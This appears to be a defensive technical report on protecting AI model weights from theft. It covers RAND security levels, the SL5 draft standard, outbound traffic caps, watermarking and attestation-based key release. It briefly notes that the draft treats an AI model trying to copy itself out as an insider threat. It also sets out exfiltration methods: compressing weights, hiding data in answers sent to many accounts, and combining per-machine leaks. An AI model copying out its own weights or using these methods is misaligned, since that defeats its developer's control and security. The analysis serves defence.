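RAND's SL5 is meant to resist the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, has begun to turn that aim into a standard. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published in March. Like RAND's SL3 set, the draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as those involving buildings and chips, and later versions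 will add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level. The Task Force mainly has in mind a laboratory where AI systems do most of the research on new AI, which would have to protect its research and software as well as its weights. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but it does not yet contain measures designed specifically for that threat.

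The weights stay inside *weight enclaves*, small isolated networks for work that needs direct access to the weights. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Each enclave must fit within one building. It belongs to a larger network that can link several sites through encrypted lines but has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

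These rules suit frozen weights better than weights in training. A training run spread across several buildings has to exchange large amounts of data throughout, which Thiergart and colleagues say may be infeasible under the cap. Each version of a finished model has to be delivered to each site only once. Engineers also have less reason to change the software that runs a finished model, so signing every program is less of a burden.

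The facility rules adapt American intelligence agencies' standards for rooms that hold top secret material. Any system that can access the protected information must be in a *red zone*, with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, generally no windows, and no wireless equipment. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops one person from following another. Shielding around the racks that process the most sensitive models must reduce escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

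Under the government rules, an official outside the project normally approves a secure room, but the draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. For hosted weights, the developer should want someone independent of the host to inspect the building, because the host's security chief may be under pressure to open a profitable service on time.

Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the form for American government clearances, and the company interviews people at SenL-4 and SenL-5 and their referees. Checks recur every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. People at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Two people must approve any operation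 on the weights, including at least one of the authorised people present.

These rules would be a large change for a cloud provider, whose technicians routinely go from rack to rack replacing failed parts. Every repair inside a red zone would need a cleared technician with a colleague, or an escort who watched the work. A developer renting such a facility would also have to rely on the provider's judgement of people it had never met.

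The draft requires accelerator chips that can refuse the host access to their memory, encrypt their connections to each other and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that some of these protections depend on the server's main processor on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and that the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Chip makers have to design such features years before production, so a host cannot simply add them to accelerators it has already bought.

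Thiergart and colleagues identify three main open questions. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, since it cannot consult classified records. They are unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in data entering the network. They also question whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the strongest states, even with devices from two manufacturers in series. If it cannot, large transfers between sites would depend on couriers.

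Government experience supports the doubt about staff. Intelligence agencies have long used secure rooms and investigated the people they clear, yet Edward Snowden took large numbers of documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. A private host would have similar buildings but weaker powers to investigate its employees.

### Weighing the case for the levels

The levels are useful mainly because they tie security to an attacker. A developer can ask whether a host would stop a criminal gang with a million dollars, which the host cannot answer with a general certificate. Several developers had already published policies committing them to stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found in 2024 that these policies did not yet set out concrete security measures. Shared levels also let a government or an insurer compare the protection different companies have promised.

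These control sets do not determine which models need which security level. RAND says its later framework for research ideas describes what an organisation probably needs to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker, and leaves the organisation to decide which insights deserve protection. An assessor has to make the same kind of decision about weights by estimating the effects of a permanent leak.

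Nobody has tested any of the levels as a whole. RAND's definitions of SL1 to SL4 use the word "likely", and the benchmarks are based on interviews and workshops, not on a comparison of companies that did and did not suffer thefts. RAND expected to correct the benchmarks and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Even a host that carried out every SL3 measure could not prove that it would withstand an OC3 attack.

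The objection is weaker for SL1 to SL3 than for the levels above them. Many of the measures come from established security practice, and a host can hire specialists to imitate a criminal gang or give a tester an employee's account. If the testers fail to reach the weights after several months of serious effort, that is fair evidence for SL3. But few private testers can imitate a state that uses secret methods and recruits staff over several years. An assessor should therefore treat SL4 and SL5 mainly as design targets and be cautious about claims to have reached them.

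A single level can also hide weak points. A host could have 250 of RAND's 262 SL3 controls (95%) in place but lack two-person approval, so one bribed administrator may be able to take the weights. Another host with 250 controls would be much safer if the missing 12 concerned minor records. Press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or slightly below" SL3 do not show which controls were missing.

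A single security level for a whole company hides differences between sites. The developer might meet SL3 at its own offices while its least secure host reaches only SL2, and a thief would choose that host. Even within SL3, a host could be strong against outside criminals and weak against its own staff, because RAND puts both kinds of attacker in the same class. A more informative rating would cover each location that holds the weights, list the controls missing there, and name the attackers who could exploit each gap.

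SL5 raises a harder problem for public cloud services. The Task Force's draft forbids connecting the protected network to the outside world and allows no publicly accessible parts, so a model inside that network could serve the company's own researchers but not the public. The draft also requires staff or software to hold and screen incoming data, including prompts, before it reaches internal systems. A popular service could not strictly screen millions of prompts without delay, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

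RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower solution, in which purpose-built centres run finished models at SL5, with strict partitions between systems and with *data diodes*, which let data pass in only one direction. Because such a centre never trains or alters a model, it needs less access and fewer programs than a research laboratory. RAND's researchers think companies could build one now, but the limited connections and fixed software would make it unsuitable for general use. It might suit a government agency with few users and a few repetitive tasks.

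Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development, which is a reason to use these restrictions sparingly. A company that accepts the delay while its rivals do not may lose customers to them. This supports Nevo's argument in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security.

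RAND's 2024 study suggests matching each model's protection to the danger it poses. A developer could run its most dangerous model in an isolated centre for a few approved users, and serve the public a less dangerous one from ordinary cloud regions at SL3 or SL4. The isolation would protect the dangerous model only if no identical copy ran anywhere less secure, so before first delivering that model to a host, the developer would have to decide whether it would ever serve the public.

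## Restricting access and outbound traffic

A model that serves the public needs a permanent outside connection, so its host cannot isolate it completely. The host can still restrict which people and programs can read the weights, and how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Access controls make a thief less likely to reach the weights, and outbound traffic limits slow the copying if one does.

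### Fewer copies and a register of them

Customer demand determines how many copies of the weights are running, but the host has more control over how many are stored. Servers often keep the weights on their own disks so that they can restart quickly, engineers make spare copies for testing, and backup software copies the weights along with other files. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places and preventing employees from simply making another copy. This leaves fewer poorly guarded copies for a thief to find.

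Keeping the weights only in a central store slows recovery. If a fault forced a thousand copies of a 1 TB model to restart together, a store sending 12.5 GB a second, the capacity of a fast network link, would take 22 hours to reload them all. To recover faster, the host must either buy a much faster store or keep some local copies and guard them as carefully as the original.

A host needs at most one backup of frozen weights, because the weights never change. RAND's 2026 guide to AI security recommends backing up model weights regularly, which makes sense while training is still changing them. If the developer keeps a master copy and can send it again, the host may not need a backup at all.

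Offering a model in more regions creates more copies of its weights. Because AWS uses a separate deployment account in each region, a model offered through Bedrock in fifteen regions probably has at least fifteen stored copies. Offering it in fewer regions would slow responses for distant customers and could exclude customers who must keep their data in their own country.

A register lists every copy, with its location, its format, the key that decrypts it, the people who approved it and the date by which the host must delete it. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each deliberate copying of the full weights and fix the number of new copies in advance. The host can compare the register with what its systems hold and investigate any unlisted copy. The register takes little work to maintain if the software that creates copies also writes the entries.

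Unlisted copies are harder to find. Compressing, encrypting or splitting a file changes its hash, so a search for known hashes finds only unaltered copies. The host should also look for large files that nobody can explain and for accounts that have read much of the weight file. RAND suggests decoys, such as a fake weight file that no employee has reason to open and that raises an alarm when opened, but notes that many experts think decoys don't work.

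### Separate accounts and staff access

A cloud account is a container for storage, machines and permissions. A login from one account has no rights in another unless somebody grants them. Bedrock runs models in separate model deployment accounts, so a thief with a customer's password, or even the developer's, gets no rights over the account that holds the weights. Separate accounts would also limit the damage from a flaw like the one Unit 42 found on Vertex AI, because a program in one developer's account could not read another developer's models.

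The accounts do not protect the weights from the Bedrock team, which owns every account, or from an intruder who controls the identity-checking system. RAND therefore also wants separate hardware. At SL3, machines that store weights do not run other organisations' programs, so the host cannot rent out their spare capacity. At SL4, the machines need at least their own room. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 storage rules, though a more specialised service might.

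Host staff occasionally need access, for example to diagnose a fault. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows nobody to have *standing access* to weights, meaning permission that an employee holds all the time. An engineer instead requests access for a particular job, and the permission expires soon afterwards. A thief who steals the engineer's password when no permission is active cannot use it to reach the weights without also getting a request approved. Waiting for approval delays repairs, which matters most when a paid service fails at night.

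RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights if strict limits apply to the output, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts it consulted said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND wrote these caps for a single organisation, so if a developer and three hosts each allowed 20 people to make copies, 80 people could copy the same model.

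AWS says it has removed all staff access to Mantle, the engine that runs Bedrock's models. According to AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog, the design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says the design applies to every Bedrock model. The promise has exceptions even for customer data. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for misuse, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

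There is less evidence on weights. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the company's chief information security officer, credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but gives no details. If operators cannot log in to a Mantle machine to read prompts, they should not be able to read the weights in its memory that way either. The design may not cover the storage from which the machine loads the weights, the keys that decrypt them, or the engineers who can change Mantle's software. An assessor should ask for evidence on each.

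### Approval by two people

Two-person approval stops a single dishonest or deceived employee, but it protects less as more people are able to approve. If each approver independently had a 1% chance of cooperating with a thief in a given year, the chance that at least two would do so is about 0.4% with 10 approvers and 26% with 100.

| People with access | Chance that at least one cooperates | Chance that at least two cooperate |
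|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

The 1% is an illustration, but for any small figure, cutting the number of people with access and requiring two of them to act together works much better than either measure alone. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because a thief who has recruited one employee can use that person to find another. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their SL5 draft, suggests rotating the duty among employees to make collusion harder.

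A host cannot have two people approve every load of a model that starts up hundreds of times a week, so they have to approve the loading software, its permissions and any exceptions to the routine instead. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code and allows no way around this check, such as an emergency override. At SL4, it adds a wait of perhaps 24 hours between proposing and approving a change, so that colleagues can notice a malicious one.

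These delays can create risk. A flaw that attackers are already using may need a fix within the hour, and NIST warns organisations to consider cases where safety depends on an immediate response. One option is to let one person shut the system down, since that cannot leak the weights, but require two people to allow any new access or outbound traffic.

### Only approved software

Ordinary servers run any program that an authorised user starts, but the host can restrict machines holding weights to programs on an approved list. An intruder with a stolen login then cannot install a copying tool. The restriction also blocks customers' own code, including doctored models like the one Unit 42 deployed.

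Approved programs can still leak weights. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight on request. Anyone who runs it enough times can collect the whole model, even though the program looks harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn more generally that a thief could combine operations that the host has authorised individually, and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a program could reveal over a million uses. The safest programs accept only text and return only the model's answer.

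These restrictions mainly burden engineers. Standard machine-learning software depends on many outside packages, and RAND doubts that popular platforms would pass a strict review. Someone would have to secure them or build a smaller replacement, and every later update would need another review. Common debugging tools also give their users full access to the weights. Hosts can avoid some of this exposure by reproducing faults on a dummy model of the same size filled with random numbers, which would be useless to a thief.

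### Verified disposal

When a developer retires a model, the host has to find and destroy every copy on the register, including those on failed drives and in backups. Under verified disposal, an entry stays open until there is evidence of destruction, such as the serial number of a shredded drive or a log showing that the host has destroyed the only key. This stops technicians and disposal contractors from recovering forgotten copies.

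If a host destroys every stored copy of the weights, it loses the warranty value of failed drives because it can no longer return them to the manufacturer. Destroying every copy can also conflict with protection against ransomware, since some backup systems are designed to block all deletion for a fixed period. A host that uses such a system should keep weights out of it from the start.

### Putting a limit on outbound traffic

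Outbound traffic limits are useful because access controls can fail in unforeseen ways, and the limits do not depend on how a thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. This reasoning covers only network traffic, not data carried out on a physical drive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as one leading developer that already uses such limits.

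Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, one way to let researchers run their own code on the weights is to limit total output to less than about 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, the limit covers every connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and is perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

The host has to limit the total data leaving through all accounts as well as the amount leaving through each one, because an intruder who took over the account management system might control them all. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, extracting a 1 TB model would take 83 years through one account but 20 months through all 50. If the thief first compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size, extracting it through all 50 would take about five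 weeks.

A host can enforce a limit in software or hardware. *SNAS* (2026) describes software that the cloud data company Snowflake uses to cap the outgoing bandwidth of each computing node, with higher default limits for larger nodes, so a commercial cloud can run per-machine caps for ordinary customers. But an intruder who takes control of the software could raise the cap. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for a physical constraint, such as a cable that cannot carry more data than the limit allows.

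Thiergart and colleagues also require a hardware cap in their SL5 draft, under their version of the SC-7(10) control. The cap is meant to make theft infeasible even if nobody detects the attempt. They state that this assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that the organisation needs other controls if they are not. To keep the output small, they suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and having a less capable model outside the boundary carry out the detailed work.

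The cap has to cover every outgoing connection. A server that handles user requests also sends logs, crash reports and performance data, often over a separate management network, and a thief could send the weights out through any of these channels. Delivering the weights to another site is also a large outgoing transfer, so it needs an approved exception or, as in the SL5 draft, encrypted physical media.

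RAND reports heated debate among its experts about limits on outbound traffic. Some thought the limits extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right for different services, because a limit's effect depends on how much data the service has to send.

### How long a theft takes

The time to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which the thief can send it. If the host has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, and copying takes *T* days, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

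A thief who copies 1 TB at 1 MB a second needs 11.6 days. With a 5% chance of detection each day, the thief has a 55% chance of finishing undetected. If the file is 16 times smaller, the copying takes 17 hours and that chance rises to 96%.

| Amount to copy | Rate | Time | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 MB a second | 11.6 days | 55% |
| 62.5 GB | 1 MB a second | 17 hours | 96% |
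| 1 TB | 100 KB a second | 116 days | 0.3% |
| 62.5 GB | 100 KB a second | 7.2 days | 69% |
| 62.5 GB | 10 KB a second | 72 days | 2% |

A cap and a detection system therefore make each other more effective. Tightening the cap gives the host's monitors more time to notice a theft, but the extra time helps little if their daily chance of detecting it is very low. At 0.1% per day, a thief who needed 116 days would still have an 89% chance of finishing.

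Hosts seldom know *p*, which makes it the weakest part of the calculation. They can estimate it by staging thefts, and RAND's SL4 benchmark includes automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. But a low detection rate is hard to measure. If the true daily chance of detection is 5%, the monitors would miss all 20 staged thefts in separate day-long trials more than a third of the time.

The formula also assumes that the monitors get a new, independent chance to detect the theft each day, which is wrong if they cannot detect the thief's method at all. If there is a 50% chance that they cannot, the thief's chance of success never falls below 50%, however long the copying takes. Brown and colleagues, whose compression study uses the same formula, acknowledge that sending data faster may make detection more likely and that their model leaves this out. An assessor should try several values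 of *p*, including zero. When *p* is zero, only the cap protects the weights, so copying them under the cap should take longer than the period for which the model needs protection.

### How far the file can shrink

The sixteenfold figure comes from Brown and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. The table gives the two models' MMLU scores after repair at each level of compression.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
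|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The paper's "sixteenfold" compression is to 1.15 bits, which is closer to fourteenfold. Qwen2-7B lost 22 points after milder compression, but its repair used only a twentieth as much text, so the experiment does not show whether compression harms larger models more or they just need more repair. An existing compression method did about as well as the new one on Qwen2-7B at the two milder settings. MMLU is also a poor measure of performance on long tasks such as writing software, where small errors can accumulate.

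The paper's larger figures, including 160-fold compression for Llama 3 70B, are projections. Its example of stealing a model with 1.8 trillion weights is also a projection and assumes 32-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues call extreme.

Compression ratios can mislead an assessor, because many hosts already store weights at 8 or 4 bits, and going from 4 bits to 1.15 shrinks the file only about 3.5 times. Assuming one bit per weight is safer, and gives 125 GB for a trillion weights whatever format the host uses. Before these experiments, RAND had similarly advised setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, partly because a thief might find a quarter of some models useful.

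The same correction weakens caps that look strict. A thief limited to 5% of a file's size per year would need 20 years to take the whole file, but only 15 months to take a copy compressed to one-sixteenth of the size. Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would resist compression, but the compressed file was only 3–10% larger, too little to change these figures much.

### Where the limits fail

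The assumption behind the SL5 cap fails for a popular service. If a host sends 50 KB of text a day to each of 100 million users, it sends 5 TB a day, five times the size of a 1 TB model. A cap on the whole service has to be higher than that. If the host sets it 20% higher to allow for busy days, an average day leaves 1 TB unused, enough for a thief to take the entire uncompressed model.

Pictures, sound and video make this much worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives about 30 KB of text a day. One picture a day raises this to 1.5 MB, half an hour of speech to 30 MB, and half an hour of video to 1.2 GB. At the video rate, 55 users' ordinary traffic in a day would be larger than a 1 TB model compressed to a sixteenth of its size.

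The host may be able to restore a useful limit on outbound traffic by separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce pictures and speech and send the final result, as Brown and colleagues suggest. The language-model servers then have to send only text, so the cap on their outbound traffic can be low. This does not work for a model that produces speech or pictures directly, and the other servers may also hold valuable weights.

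The host can also lower the cap by compressing answers. Text compresses well, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that weights are generally harder to compress, so compression helps the host more than the thief. Brown and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because a thief can accept errors in the weights that a customer would not accept in an answer. *Haiku to Opus* also proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The strongest model would send only a few bits in answer to a less capable model's questions, and the less capable model would write the reply. That might suit a dangerous model with few users, but customers who pay for the strongest model may not accept a weaker one's writing.

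A thief can also stay under any cap by hiding stolen data inside ordinary answers to accounts that the thief controls. Brown and colleagues modelled this for their 1.8-trillion-weight example, assuming 200,000 such accounts and a tenth of each answer available for hidden data. On their assumptions, extracting the full 3.6 TB through text alone would take about 16 years, or about six months after 32-fold compression. If each account also received one picture a day, extracting the compressed weights would take under four days. These figures depend on unmeasured guesses, but they show that the type of output a service sends can matter more than how much the weights are compressed.

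*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the model's answers for signs of tampering. It also recommends that the host verify its users' identities and require every message leaving the server to match an incoming request, so that an intruder on the server cannot send data unprompted. Checking answers takes computing power and may involve reading private conversations. Identity checks drive away some customers, but they would make it much harder to run 200,000 false accounts.

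### Caps on each machine and private copies

A host can cap outbound traffic for each group of accelerators instead of the whole service. If a thousand copies of the model share the 5 TB of daily traffic equally, each sends 5 GB. In the table, every arrangement has 20% headroom, and the thief is assumed to use only that headroom because taking more would interrupt customers. The thief wants a 62.5 GB compressed copy of the weights, and the host has a 5% chance of noticing each day.

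| Where the cap applies | Normal traffic per day | Unused allowance per day | Time to copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole public service | 5 TB | 1 TB | 1.5 hours | More than 99% |
| One public copy | 5 GB | 1 GB | 62.5 days | 4% |
| 100 public copies under one thief's control | 500 GB | 100 GB | 15 hours | 97% |
| A private copy for 2,000 staff | 100 MB | 20 MB | 8.6 years | Close to zero |

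Capping outbound traffic per machine instead of across the whole service lengthens a theft from hours to months, with little effect on users if the host spreads requests evenly. A thief willing to crowd out customers could use the full 6 GB a day and finish in about ten days, though the slower answers might draw attention.

Per-machine caps on outbound traffic lose their benefit if a thief can break into many machines, because every machine holds an identical copy of the weights and pieces taken from different machines can be combined. Machines that run the same software and accept the same administrator's login are likely to be compromised together. The caps therefore need separate credentials for each group of machines and an alarm that adds up unusual traffic across all of them. RAND similarly recommends adding up suspicious behaviour across users to catch many false accounts acting together.

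A private copy, which serves one customer or the developer's own staff, comes much closer to meeting the SL5 assumption. If 2,000 people each receive 50 KB a day, the total is about 36 GB a year, less than 4% of a 1 TB model. Even with the headroom, the cap would stay within RAND's 5% figure for SL4. But a strict cap on private copies protects a model only if it has no public copies, and the host must still guard against someone carrying the weights out on a drive.

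None of these arrangements protects a small model. An 8-billion-weight model is 1 GB at one bit per weight, so a thief could steal it in a day through the unused outbound allowance of a single public copy.

### Tracing a stolen copy

If the limits fail, a hidden signature in the weights, or *forensic watermark*, may at least let the owner identify which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues tested one that spreads 128 bits across the weights of one layer and takes a tenth of a second to add on a single accelerator. Further training corrupted fewer than 3% of its raw bits, few enough for an error-correcting code to repair. They consider watermarking the most promising of the three defences they studied, ahead of making the weights harder to compress and regularly transforming them.

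A thief might unintentionally damage the mark by compressing the weights. The mark's resistance to compression and deliberate removal needs testing before a court or an insurer relies on the result.

Watermarks also complicate the register, because copies with different marks have different hashes. The host can no longer check every copy against one published hash and has to record a separate hash for each. The developer should add a different mark for each host before delivery, because a host that marked its own copies could dispute or alter the evidence against it. The host can then add marks that identify its regions or servers.

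A watermark does not slow the copying, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights.

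## Encrypting weights and releasing keys only to verified machines

Even with access rules and outbound traffic limits, the weights are still readable on machines that the host's administrators control. Encryption can reduce the number of people a developer has to trust, but only if the host does not hold the key and the weights stay protected while the model runs.

### Why ordinary encryption leaves running weights readable

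Cloud providers encrypt data in three states, according to *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024): stored on disks, travelling over networks, and in use by a processor. Encryption in storage protects against disk theft, and encryption in transit protects against cable tapping. Neither helps while the model is running, because the accelerator needs unencrypted weights to compute. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model.

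On an ordinary server, the weights are unencrypted in main memory and on the links to the accelerators, where the host's own software can access them. Some hosts advertise encryption in use. Luqman and colleagues compared the large providers in 2024 and found that these protections mostly covered the main processor, and that the providers' promises about models repeated their promises about customer data. An assessor should ask whether the advertised protection also covers accelerators.

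Who can decrypt the stored weights depends on who manages the key. A developer that manages its own key inside the host's service can log each use and cut off access, but the host's programs still use the key whenever they load the model, as they do with adapted models on Bedrock. If the developer instead keeps the key in its own offices, the host can't read the file until a machine starts. The key then has to enter that machine's memory, where an administrator could copy it.

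Moving the key is therefore not enough. The developer also needs a machine that the host can run but not inspect, and proof that the machine meets this condition before sending it the key.

### From an isolated start to a decrypted model

Confidential computing isolates the machine, and attestation verifies it. The main products for server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, run a whole virtual machine in memory that the processor encrypts with a key the host's software never holds. NVIDIA sells the most widely used version for accelerators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this version works only together with one of the processor products. The protected virtual machine takes control of the accelerator, and the two agree on keys that encrypt everything passing between them.

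For attestation, each chip contains a secret from which it derives a signing key. The chip signs a report on its hardware, its firmware and the software it has loaded, which it identifies by a hash called a *measurement*. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a developer can use these reports:

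1. The developer builds and signs the software for the virtual machine, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy that says which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. The host prepares a server and starts the protected virtual machine from the developer's software.
3. A verifier sends the machine a *nonce*, a random number for one use only. The machine collects signed reports from the processor and the accelerator and ties them to the nonce, so nobody can pass the check by replaying an old report.
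4. The verifier compares the reports with the approved values. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, disabled security features, stale reports and revoked certificates.
5. The key service confirms who is requesting the key and what the verifier found, then sends the key through an encrypted channel into the protected machine.
6. The machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, loads them onto the accelerators and starts answering requests.

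The developer withdraws access by changing the policy, so that the key service refuses the next request. No new copy of the model can then start, but machines already running still have the decrypted weights in memory. To cover those machines, the developer can require the software to renew its permission, perhaps daily, and erase the weights if it cannot. The host could not remove this rule without changing the software's measurement. However, a long outage of the key service would shut down every copy of the model and interrupt a paid service.

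The security of this sequence depends on who runs the key service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assumes the host can be trusted to keep the machines running but not to hold keys or unencrypted weights, and it states that the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If the host's staff administer the key service, one of them could rewrite the policy to accept a machine without isolation. The developer or an independent company should therefore run the service, and two people should have to approve each policy change.

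Attestation also can't show that software is secure, because it proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct" (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). A program with a flaw that let users read out the weights would still have the right measurement and receive the key. This matters most in a managed model service, where the host writes the software. Unless the developer can examine each version and approve its measurement, the attestation reports only confirm that the host is running the software it chose. Examining each version takes a lot of work when the host updates the software often.

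An audit of a working service suggests how many mistakes are possible around the hardware. The security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Inference, which Meta uses to process AI requests on isolated machines. The service protects users' messages, not secret weights, but it relies on the same kind of isolation. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, of which Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. Meta chose to leave the other eight, which were low-severity or informational. A host that has never commissioned such an audit probably has similar mistakes that nobody has found.

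### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for this kind of key release, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer". The same mechanism can protect weights from a cloud host.

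Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how a protected program obtains the weight key. The program first requests a single-use challenge from a *key broker*, the service that decides whether to release the key. The processor, and the accelerator where the developer requires it, then produce reports that tie together the challenge, the measurement of the running program and a temporary *transport key*. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, their revocation status, and whether the reports are fresh. If everything matches, it encrypts the weight key so that only that program can decrypt it. Including the transport key in the reports stops somebody from passing the checks with one machine and collecting the weight key with another.

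OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let an outsider rebuild the program from its source code and confirm that the published version matches, but they provide little evidence about whether the program is secure.

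The public test suite is narrower than OPAQUE's own trials. Its 91 checks use made-up certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the accelerator. The quick demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. Passing all 91 checks shows that the software's logic works but provides no evidence about the host's own servers.

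An assessor should therefore ask for the exchange to run on the machines that will hold the weights. Testing whether the broker refuses bad requests is more informative than watching it grant good ones. The testers can change one file in the approved software, use old firmware, replay an earlier report, or send a request from a machine without isolation, and none of these should obtain the key. For a leading developer's model, the test should also cover all the accelerators that share the weights, because a single H100 can hold only a small model.

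The standard also has a limit that no test of the broker would reveal. A valid signature shows that it was made with a genuine chip's signing key, but the broker cannot determine whether the chip made it or a thief who had extracted the key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to published research on physical attacks.

### What accelerators protect

The protection differs between generations of NVIDIA's chips. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, and its successors, including the B200, to Blackwell.

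| Where the weights are | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the processor and the accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Direct links between accelerators | Unprotected | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Restricted access, unencrypted | Restricted access, and probably unencrypted |
| Under physical probing of the chip | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model |

Published accounts disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell introduced memory encryption, but the researchers could not test the chips because no cloud provider then offered them in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues say that memory is unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell because encrypting every access would be too slow. In the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA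 Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid say that the weights stay encrypted in accelerator memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts covers only transfers, commands and the links between accelerators. The detailed accounts support Jain and colleagues, so an assessor should assume that the memory is unencrypted unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise for the particular chip.

The chip blocks an administrator who has only software access from reading its unencrypted memory. Someone who could physically probe the memory could read it, but Gu and colleagues consider this difficult because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor cores, and an attacker would be likely to destroy the chip. Probing is therefore a method for well-funded attackers, whereas tapping a server's ordinary memory modules is much easier.

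The accelerator's protection also depends on the server's main processor. The protected virtual machine has full power to configure the accelerator, so an attacker who breaks into that machine also defeats the accelerator's protection. Gu and colleagues list a dozen published studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's isolation, which the manufacturers must fix with updates. An assessor can check that the key policy excludes firmware older than the latest security fix.

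NVIDIA's design is also hard for outsiders to inspect. NVIDIA has not published full specifications, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. They reported their security findings to the company. A developer that relies on the design is trusting NVIDIA much as it trusts Intel or AMD.

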